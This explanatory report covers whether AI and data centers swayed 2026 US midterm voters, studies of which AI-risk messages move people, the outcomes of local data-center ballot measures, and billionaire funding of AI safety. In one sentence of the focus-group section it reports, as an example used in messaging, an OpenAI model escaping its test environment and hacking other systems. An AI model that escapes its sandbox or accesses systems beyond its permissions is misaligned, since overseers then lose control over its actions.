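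The AP's and CBS's results are consistent with coming from the same survey. In the AP's version, about a quarter of voters called AI "crucial", according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026), and CBS reported that data centers were a major factor for over half. The four news organizations' reports that AI swayed most voters therefore amount to a single finding. The AP says the survey reached roughly 100,000 voters, so chance errors are small and the main uncertainty is what people meant by their answers.

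News reports even differ on what respondents were asked about. NBC's 56 percent refers to data centers in Nazzaro and Frazin's article but to both AI and data centers in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The AP's quarter refers to AI. NBC's question probably combined the two. If so, the 56 percent includes both people thinking about their water supply and people thinking about losing control of AI, with no way to separate them.

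The 56 percent is a middling score compared with how the same voters rated other factors. About nine in ten called the cost of living a crucial or major factor, and CBS News (2026) found about the same for government corruption. The gap is at least as wide when counting only "crucial" ratings. Majorities of women, Latinos and young voters called the cost of living "crucial", according to another exit poll analysis from CBS News (2026), while 23 percent of all voters said the same of AI or data centers.

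The exit poll also asked voters to pick the most important issue from a list. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that about four in ten chose the economy and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, or about 70 percent combined. Since 56 percent called AI or data centers a crucial or major factor, at least a quarter of the electorate must have done so while choosing the economy or democracy as the top issue.

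### Expecting extinction but ranking other issues higher

A poll by the magazine The Argument shows the widest gap between a belief about AI and its political weight. Jain reports that 27 percent of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. Exactly a quarter of the sample thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

Subtracting that quarter from the 27 percent leaves about 2 percent of voters who both thought extinction likely and ranked AI highly, or roughly one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely. About 4 percent of voters ranked AI highly without thinking extinction likely, or roughly one in 18 of the other 73 percent. Both ratios are approximate because of rounding, but they differ little. Believing that AI will probably wipe out humanity seems to have had little to do with treating it as a top political issue.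 About two-thirds of the voters who ranked AI highly didn't think extinction was likely, so they must have had other reasons for ranking it highly.

People care about many things that don't fit on a list of two issues, so the poll's headline goes too far in concluding that these voters "don't care". Some may expect extinction in a century, or doubt that any candidate could prevent it. Others may tell a pollster that extinction is likely without believing it the way they believe that rent is due. Jain argues that AI's dangers stay theoretical until voters see the effects in their own lives, and compares this with abortion before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. Ending *Roe* was already unpopular, but polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with Jain, worried that only a crisis would make AI salient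 in the same way.

The comparison with the end of *Roe* is imperfect because that decision changed the law on a particular day, and voters knew which party to blame. Harm from AI could arrive gradually, or in a form that lets each party blame the other.

### Was 2026 "the AI election"?

In the final days of the campaign, AI safety groups said that the issue of AI was changing people's votes. Industry-backed groups replied that people don't dislike AI enough to change their vote, and accused the safety groups of preparing to take credit for victories that had other causes. Hashim and colleagues thought the truth was in between, and predicted that no candidate could credibly claim that AI had decided the race.

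The exit poll supports the industry's side on what decided the election, since its leading explanations were prices and the president. About two-thirds of voters said Trump's policies had fueled inflation, and CBS called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump" in an analysis that did not mention AI. Little in the voters' answers supports the view of Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute, who told Reuters that the results looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. In Wisconsin, a typical case, a Marquette poll found strong opposition to data centers, but voters ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

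Voters who disliked data centers didn't necessarily abandon candidates who welcomed them. Most Republicans in the exit poll opposed a new data center in their area and still voted mainly for Republicans, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Party loyalty or another issue may have mattered more to them than the data center.

The best statistical evidence on the other side comes from an August survey of 1,000 adults, described in TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Among opponents of data centers, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 percent for the Republican. That gap alone proves little, because Democrats are more likely to oppose data centers. But the link between opposing data centers and planning to vote Democratic remained after the researchers controlled for party,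 ideology and demographics.

That makes an effect plausible but does not establish one. A single survey cannot show whether opposition to data centers led people to support Democrats or Democrats' campaigning turned people against data centers. Anger about electricity prices might also have led people to do both. Interviewing the same voters before and after the issue took off would help distinguish these explanations.

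Voters also approved local limits on data centers in 40 of 41 ballot contests. These votes measure people's opinions more than how much the issue matters to them, because people who were already voting could support the limits without giving up anything else they wanted. In a Quinnipiac poll, nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to support a hypothetical candidate who favored stricter guardrails on AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). This question has a similar flaw, because real candidates also have a party and a position on abortion, so a voter can sincerely prefer guardrails and still vote for a candidate who opposes them.

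Polling also casts doubt on the claim that AI helped Democrats. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that in September, voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI. TechRadar puts the split at 42 to 40 percent, effectively a tie, and people can hardly vote on an issue when they see no difference between the parties. But the poll came before Trump spoke out against guardrails, so the choice may have looked clearer by November.

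### Could a small group of voters still matter?

Brad Carson, who leads the Public First network, makes a different case for AI's importance. He sees politics as "stitching together intense voters", even when they are a small part of the electorate. Hashim and colleagues add that neither gun safety nor abortion has ever been a top-five issue for most voters, yet the people who vote on them can be numerous enough to swing elections. By this reasoning, AI could also affect elections if enough people voted on it, even if most voters did not.

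This is less far-fetched than AI's low ranking suggests. In Echelon's June survey, 4 percent of respondents chose AI as one of their two issues, compared with 2 percent each for abortion and gun rights. Hashim and colleagues also note that AI ranked above crime, gun policy and racism in the Times/Siena poll of battleground states. That ranking deserves less weight, because fewer than 1 percent of voters named AI. In a sample of 1,500, half a percent is seven or eight people, so a few different answers could change the order of the lowest-ranked issues.

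A rough calculation shows what such a group could do in a two-candidate race. Each person who switches sides takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by two votes:

change in margin = 2 × (the group's share of voters) × (the fraction of the group that switches)

Suppose the group is 3 percent of voters, the share that picked AI in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. If one in ten of them switches in the same direction, the margin moves by 0.6 points, which matters only in a very close race. If half of them switch, it moves by 3 points, which would decide many competitive seats. If the group is 0.5 percent, as in the Times/Siena poll, one in ten switching would move the margin by only 0.1 points. Someone who votes only because of AI moves the margin by one vote, while someone who switches moves it by two.

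None of these polls measures what fraction of the people who pick AI from a list of issues would switch their vote over it. Picking AI takes no commitment, and those who do may want different things. Some may want a ban on powerful systems, others may want cheaper electricity, and a few may think the government is holding AI back. Voters who care most about guns or abortion usually know which party is on their side, and established organizations tell them how each candidate has voted. Carson's argument describes what AI voters could become if someone organized them, but it doesn't show that they already behaved this way in 2026. Carson also has an interest in the idea, since Public First exists to organize such voters.

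Campaigns acted as though AI could move votes. In almost half of the key House races, the Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI or data centers in its "redbox" messages, the public notes that signal to outside groups what their ads should say. A Trump-backed super PAC attacked Democrats over their own ties to data centers. The Republicans' Senate campaign committee had warned that the issue was an "anchor" around the neck of Jon Husted, who later lost Ohio's Senate race to Sherrod Brown. That warning is more persuasive than environmental groups' later claims of credit, because Republicans had no reason to exaggerate the problem.

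Campaigns can misjudge voters, and most of these messages were about tax breaks and power bills rather than catastrophic risk. One exception was a Montana ad in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause human extinction. Still, politicians respond to what they believe voters care about, and that belief seems to have changed quickly. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that only 6 percent of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centers to be among voters' top three issues. By October, technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic ad spending, ahead of crime.

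## Which worries move people to act: extinction, jobs, children or data centers?

When researchers asked Americans which warnings about AI would make them sign a petition or contact a representative, warnings about jobs and children did best and those about extinction did worst. The researchers did not test messages about data centers, the AI issue on which Americans have acted most visibly. In 2026, residents of dozens of towns packed council meetings, gathered signatures and voted to restrict data centers. They talked more about power bills, water and farmland than about AI's risks to humanity.

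### Eighteen messages on six themes

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 short messages in an online survey of 1,063 Americans on October 20–21, 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk (extinction and disasters nearly as final).

The survey used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), which makes people choose between messages instead of rating each one. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the strongest and weakest of four messages drawn at random from the 18. A message scored above zero if people picked it as strongest more often than as weakest.

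Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can greatly lower its average. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message about AI being a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". Without that message, the theme averaged zero. Extinction might also have scored higher with better messages.

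Messages about weapons of mass destruction built with AI's help appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Such weapons are also a catastrophic risk, which complicates the idea that people don't respond to warnings of catastrophe. People may respond better to a disaster they can picture, such as an attack, than to one that resembles nothing they know.

MaxDiff also compares messages only with each other, so one has to come first even if none would make anyone act. The survey recorded what people said would move them, not what they did. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A jobs message could therefore rank first and still produce few calls to Congress. Messages about children had the most consistent scores and did well even among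 people without children.

The authors work at the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they wrote the paper partly to argue for a campaign strategy. They suggest that extinction did badly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unrelated to their own experience. Psychologists have found each of these tendencies in other settings, but the authors acknowledge that they have no experiment showing that the tendencies affect how people respond to AI risk.

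Google searches offer indirect evidence of which worries move people to act. Searches for "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" rose sharply in August 2025, when the news covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had been confiding in a chatbot. Searches for "AI extinction" had stayed low despite two years of open letters and summits. Searching takes little commitment, but Raine's death seems to have led more people to look up AI regulation than experts' warnings had.

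### Who responds to the extinction argument

An unfamiliar argument is unlikely to persuade people when a survey presents it in one sentence. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured the effect of an hour-long event at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

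People in the survey estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. It rose from 50 to 70 percent, which makes the change look bigger than it was. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

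Newcomers to the argument changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

These people had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and there was no comparison group. Some may also have given the answer they thought the speaker, one of the study's two authors, wanted. The survey measured beliefs rather than willingness to act, and in The Argument's poll, expecting extinction had little to do with ranking AI as a top issue.

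A message that does little for the average voter could still strongly move a few people. Trippenbach and colleagues note that warnings of mortal danger moved people already in AI safety, including themselves, and conclude that such people are unusual. An average MaxDiff score can't show whether a message that most people dismiss turns one person in a hundred into an activist, and an issue public needs only a small minority of such people.

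Critics of extinction warnings worry that talk of doom distracts people from harms that AI already causes. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Most of the 10,800 participants were American, and the rest were British. The researchers randomly assigned them to read five news headlines with short introductions about either existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, or to a control group that read nothing.

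Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi report seven estimates of this effect, and six were positive, though most of these were too small or uncertain to count as real increases. The seventh was negative: people in the second experiment rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the third experiment.

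Every group, including people who had just read about catastrophe, also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. The experiments measured beliefs right after people read a few headlines, so they can't rule out that warnings of catastrophe distract journalists or lawmakers, whose time is limited, from immediate harms.

### Why a jobs forecast may not be enough

Warning people that AI will soon take jobs does little to change which policies they support. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three forecasts, in which "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs to automation but did not meaningfully change their support for government responses such as retraining (UC Merced, *People Don't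 Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, 2025).

Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests messages for Democrats, found more political potential in a message that combined job losses with a villain and a remedy. Between January 2025 and March 2026, it used survey experiments to measure how much each of more than 1,000 social media and influencer-style videos increased support for Democrats. The firm's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* reports that videos with a populist message about AI increased that support more than videos on other topics.

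The firm's example warns that AI will eliminate most jobs within five years and accuses corporations of planning to keep the profits. It promises anyone who loses a job to AI a new one, income protection up to $250,000, free health care and secure housing, all paid for by corporations and billionaires. Viewers may have responded more to these guarantees than to fear of AI. Their answers also measured support for a party, which is different from support for AI regulation and is weak evidence of how they will vote.

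The two studies measured different outcomes, so their results don't contradict each other. People may need someone to blame and something to demand before a forecast becomes a political issue. Blue Rose's March survey of 6,594 adults fits this reading. In it, 79 percent were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses, while 56 percent were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI within a year. Given a choice, 58 percent preferred helping displaced workers even if that limited technology companies' profits, and 20 percent preferred giving the companies incentives to keep innovating.

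The same survey shows that mentioning AI can inflate worry. 52 percent of respondents were concerned about losing a job within a year for any reason, compared with 56 percent when the question specified AI. The broader question includes job losses caused by AI, so it should have drawn at least as much concern. In an earlier survey, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although Blue Rose found that it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year.

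### How data centers turned worry into action

Opposition to data centers was growing before 2026. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, found that local opponents blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion between March and June 2025. Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) notes that construction was booming at the time, so some of the increase may be because there were more projects to oppose.

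Public opinion then turned quickly. In September 2025, a poll by Heatmap, a climate and energy news outlet, found that 44 percent of Americans supported building data centers and 42 percent opposed it, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). By August 2026, Heatmap found that 75 percent opposed data centers in their own community, The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports. Differences in wording may account for part of that rise, but Quinnipiac's September poll found a similar share, 72 percent, opposed to a new data center in their community.

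Electricity costs were a large part of the concern about data centers. Brookings cites a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 77 percent worried that data centers would raise their electricity rates. Jamil Davis, who canvassed northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, said people brought up utility bills and data centers almost every time, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

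Opposition to data centers also crossed the usual political lines. *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026) describes conservative ranchers and farmers joining left-leaning environmental groups over water and shrinking farmland. Building trades unions supported data centers because their members build them, and often answered residents' complaints at council meetings. By August, candidates in both parties were attacking opponents for welcoming data centers, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election*. In Wyoming, the Republican Chuck Gray won a House primary after running ads that promised to stop data centers.

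Brookings argues that data centers became a way for people to express broader worries about AI because residents have some control over them. Technology companies decide when to release a model, but a data center needs local permits, so residents know who makes the decision and can attend the meeting where it is made.

Upper Sandusky, Ohio, shows that local opposition to data centers can succeed with little organizing. After Smartland Energy proposed a $900 million data center there, residents filled public meetings until the company withdrew its zoning request. Lawyers at Conserve Ohio then drafted a ban on data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts. Angela Huffman, a resident who is also president of the advocacy group Farm Action, describes the petition drive in Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. Organizers had heard they needed 155 valid signatures and submitted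 301, of which officials accepted 192. They then learned that the city charter required 212. With hours left, they collected 50 more, and officials accepted 37. The measure qualified by 17 signatures, and more than 76 percent of voters approved it.

The same method takes far more work in a larger place. Commissioners in Coweta County, Georgia, voted 3–2 in April to rezone land for Project Sail, a $17 billion data center campus. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Voters force referendum in effort to stop $17B 'Project Sail' data center* (2026) reports that volunteers spent the summer collecting signatures in parking lots and at local events. They needed signatures from 10 percent of the county's registered voters, or 10,971 people, and election officials verified 11,065, according to CBS News' *Coweta County data center referendum petition moves to special election*. The county will vote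 on January 12, 2027, on whether to repeal the rezoning and ban all data centers.

People who fear a catastrophe from misaligned AI have no equivalent of a zoning board to petition, and a few companies and officials in Washington make the important decisions.

### How many ballot measures did the industry lose?

Voters sided against data centers on 40 of 41 local measures on November 3, according to the best-documented count, from the elections encyclopedia Ballotpedia. They approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that favored them (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* gives the same total after complete counts.

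Other published counts use different lists and dates. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a results tracker run by a polling firm, combined Ballotpedia's list with other roundups, election office records and local reporting, which probably explains why it includes more measures. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gives the tracker's figures from early the next morning. Of 45 measures, voters had restricted data centers in 33 and were on course to do so in six, restrictions had lost in one, and five places had yet to report. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) later put the firm's total at 44 restrictive results. Common Dreams counted 43 restrictive results out of 44. In every count, the industry won once, in Harwood, North Dakota.

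Ballotpedia's count for the whole year includes six earlier votes, all of which went against data centers. By November 13, 46 of 47 measures had gone against them (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). The industry then won two measures in Clarksville, Arkansas, on December 1, making the total 46 of 49. Hollis, Maine, and Mandan, North Dakota, vote later in December.

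Headlines about voters "banning" data centers exaggerate what these measures do. This is how Bonatesta's 40 results break down:

| What voters did on November 3 | Number of measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban, such as one on large facilities | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules | 2 |
| Required voter approval for certain projects | 2 |
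| Required financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Defeated a non-binding statement of support | 7 |
| Defeated a rezoning (all in Wilmington, Ohio) | 4 |
| Defeated another measure favoring a data center | 2 |

Nine of the 40 results were advisory. State law often protects already approved projects, as The National Law Review notes, so some of the binding measures may come too late to stop the projects that prompted them. Other binding measures had immediate effects. More than 78 percent of voters in Sunbury, Ohio, backed a 25-megawatt limit that blocked Amazon's planned $2 billion data center, according to Common Dreams.

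The 40 victories are also weaker evidence of national opinion than they appear. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favors light regulation, stresses that Ohio held 21 of the 41 contests. Citizens had initiated more than half of the measures, mostly in places where a proposal had already angered people. An October poll by Ohio Northern University found 55 percent of Ohio adults opposed to data centers in their communities, but the restrictions in Sunbury, Granville, Hubbard and Urbana each won at least 76 percent of the vote. Those towns were probably more hostile to data centers than the rest of the state to begin with, or their campaigns changed some minds.

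Harwood and Clarksville are examples of when opposition to data centers loses. Harwood voters rejected, by 325 to 105, a measure that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large developments (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The measure would not have applied to the multibillion-dollar facility that Applied Digital was already building, and the mayor disputed that the vote was a simple referendum on data centers. A councilman feared that if the measure passed, the company would detach its site from the town, which would then lose the tax revenue, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

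In Clarksville, about 65 percent of roughly 1,000 voters approved bond financing for a $6.6 billion project that was already under construction. The developer, Serverfarm, had given $150,000 to the local school district and opened an office in town. Debra Hobbs, who helped force the vote, thought this spending had won people over, according to WKNO's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026). In both towns, the project was under way and its benefits, like its drawbacks, were local.

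### Do power bills and chatbots lead to rules on catastrophic risk?

Trippenbach and colleagues favor a strategy in which AI safety advocates lead with everyday harms and hope that public support carries over to rules on the most powerful systems. They compare it to environmental politics, in which separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy security merged into one lasting cause. Their main example is suicide linked to chatbots. Outrage over those deaths could lead lawmakers to require safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, and regulators could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks.

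Some evidence suggests that people can connect current AI problems to future catastrophe. In July and August 2026, Engagious, a firm that studies how audiences respond to messages, ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women recorded their reactions on dials. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence worked with all four groups. It began with current problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, moved to warning signs, including an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophe. This suggests that people accept warnings of catastrophe more readily at the end of an argument than at the start. However, focus groups are small and unrepresentative, and a favorable reaction in the room may not last.

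In the June poll by the AI Policy Institute, adding AI rules to the alternative cut support for a local data center ban by 19 points. If the wording of the options didn't cause the difference, about a fifth of voters would trade a local ban for rules on AI, so their objection can't be only about noise or water. The technology writer Brian Merchant claims more broadly in *A generative election* (2026) that voters see inequality, data centers, AI and billionaires' political spending as linked. That link would help AI populists at least as much as AI safety, since it directs anger at the industry's wealth and power rather than concern at losing control of AI.

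There is also good evidence that many opponents of data centers are not worried about AI. Kristin Wade, who gathered signatures in Coweta County, works in technology and told CBS News that data centers are necessary for the country's future, but objected to putting one on rural conservation land. In Conneaut, Ohio, the organizer Joel Specht opposed any development on viable farmland, according to WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026). The Annenberg surveys also support this, since opposition to local data centers rose while views on AI's effect on the country hardly changed.

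Companies can also satisfy these opponents without making AI safer. Soon after the election, the industry group Infrastructure for America published a "Good Actor Pledge", whose signatories promise to be transparent, pay for their own power, use less water and create local jobs. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and others had already signed a pledge backed by President Trump to pay for the power generation and grid upgrades their projects need. If the companies keep these promises, they could remove much of the anger over electricity bills while training the same models. And if a town refuses a data center, the developer may build it in another town.

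Trippenbach and colleagues warn that campaigns about children's safety may similarly go no further than age limits or parental controls for chatbots, which reassure the public without giving regulators any new ability to examine powerful systems. Industry could also portray the whole subject as a moral panic.

Nobody has directly tested whether everyday campaigns build or reduce support for catastrophic-risk rules. Hoes and Gilardi's results are mildly encouraging, because they suggest that people can worry about one kind of AI harm without worrying less about another. But they tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from everyday harms, so everyday campaigns could still distract people from catastrophic risk. In a better experiment, researchers would tell some people that companies had agreed to pay for their own electricity or restrict children's chatbots, then ask everyone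 whether they still wanted mandatory testing of the most powerful models. If support were lower in the first group, progress on everyday issues would be substituting for catastrophic-risk rules.

Whether an everyday issue leads to AI safety rules probably depends on which issue a campaign chooses. A law on chatbots has to address how companies design and test their models, so lawmakers could extend it from preventing self-harm to preventing help with building weapons. A 25-megawatt limit on data centers restricts their electricity use but gives nobody the authority to inspect the AI inside. Data centers have brought out more voters, but chatbot laws are a more direct route to the rules that AI safety advocates want.

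## How did AI safety come to be seen as a billionaires' project?

A few people who made fortunes in technology have funded most AI safety work, and the largest share by far has come from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Most of their grants are public, but people disagree about what the money bought. Since 2023, journalists, rival researchers, Republican politicians and OpenAI have accused the field's donors of hidden influence, and some of the accusations go well beyond the evidence.

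### Who paid for the field

Moskovitz and Tuna give mainly through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its founders and many early employees sympathized with effective altruism, a movement to do the most good using evidence and reasoning, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). By October 2023, Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models, according to *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023).

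The sums have since grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports funding of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, covering technical safety research, security and bringing people into the field. In September 2026 the organization expected to commit more than $1 billion by the end of the year. Its largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organization led by Geoffrey Irving.

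Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by a small grantmaking platform, estimates what the main funders give:

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
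| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Many of these figures are best guesses, and the totals count some money twice because funders give to one another. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because it includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Even so, most of the money clearly comes from Coefficient, which supplied about 72 percent of the 2025 total and should supply about 54 percent in 2026. Its share is falling because other funders are growing even faster. The largest newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Its $250 million is among the least certain figures because it had not published a list of the grants by November 1.

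Moskovitz also gives outside Coefficient. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, was for years the only donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but in its main 2026 round Tallinn put up $34.1 million and Moskovitz $29.0 million. Coefficient, in turn, directs some money from other donors. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026) that this came to more than $200 million in 2025, and Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports a total of more than $1 billion for all causes. Effective altruists themselves debate the dependence on one funder, as in a 2026 forum post titled *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*.

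Sam Bankman-Fried, another early donor to efforts to reduce AI risk, did lasting damage to the field's reputation. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic, and the stake later sold for $884 million, which went toward repaying FTX's customers, according to Fortune (2025).

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, defended this kind of funding to Smith, arguing that philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical argument but might never persuade half the voters. This reasonably explains why AI safety needed rich donors when hardly anyone else took it seriously. It also implies that the money came before any public demand, which is what critics complain about.

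### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Politico's Brendan Bordelon made these grants a political story with *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article centered on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that was paying more than a dozen AI fellows to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first group of fellows. Each of the three senators leading on AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing AI developers, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

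Bordelon also reported on who funded the think tanks that advise officials. Open Philanthropy had given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), almost all of the center's funding, and more than $15 million that spring to the RAND Corporation. In an email to other policy groups, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott said he had shared a licensing plan with about 40 congressional staffers, and he asked the groups to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he asked because the document wasn't final.

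Open Philanthropy and Moskovitz also had ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz had joined Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and an Open Philanthropy program officer, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with her brother Dario, who runs the company. Anthropic later hired Karnofsky.

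Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program pursued no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk and did not steer fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the organization had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Both pointed out that other organizations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows, and a 1970 law allows it. Senate offices said senators made their own decisions.

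Some of these answers were incomplete. Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that ideological diversity was welcome and no particular worldview was required. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the arrangement suggested an attempt to hide the source of the fellows' money, and called for full disclosure.

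The article showed that one donor's money had bought unusual access to the people writing AI policy, with too little disclosure. In Schmidt's terms, this is a serious complaint about throughput. The article did not identify a fellow who had changed a bill to suit a donor. The main expert critics in the article, the computer scientists Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had an interest of their own. Both wanted Congress to deal with present harms such as bias, so they were competing with Open Philanthropy's grantees for its attention. Venkatasubramanian feared that Congress would act on AI only once before its attention moved on.

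A week after Politico's article, Matsakis described several young policy organizations with roots in effective altruism. One was the AI Policy Institute, whose polls advocates now often cite. Its founder, Daniel Colson, had co-directed a project to start effective altruism groups at every college, and anonymous donors from technology and finance had supplied the institute's first money. In early 2024, VentureBeat asked outsiders for their views. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, which competes with Anthropic, attacked effective altruism as a justification for amassing wealth. Mark Beall, who had led AI policy at the Defense Department, denied that anyone had duped officials, saying the Pentagon had been working on AI risks long before effective altruists arrived in Washington.

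Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, then used the story against the Biden administration, naming Moskovitz in 2024 letters to federal agencies and arguing that large AI companies were shaping policy from the inside. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) later added to the case with government records showing that Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, brought in Ben Buchanan from the center to work on AI policy at the White House. Buchanan helped design limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep.

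Moskovitz was connected to the White House through CSET, but this does not show that he or Anthropic influenced the export rules. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary, and the federal government reimbursed it each month. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior staff. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often choose people who already agree with them.

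### Would safety rules protect the biggest companies?

The most damaging accusation is regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to benefit themselves at the public's expense. Raji made a version of it in 2023, arguing that a licensing system would entrench the few companies that could cope with it.

The argument depends on fixed costs. If complying with a rule costs $5 million a year, a company with $5 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while a startup with $10 million in revenue spends half. A strict rule could therefore help a large company despite raising its costs, because it hurts smaller competitors more.

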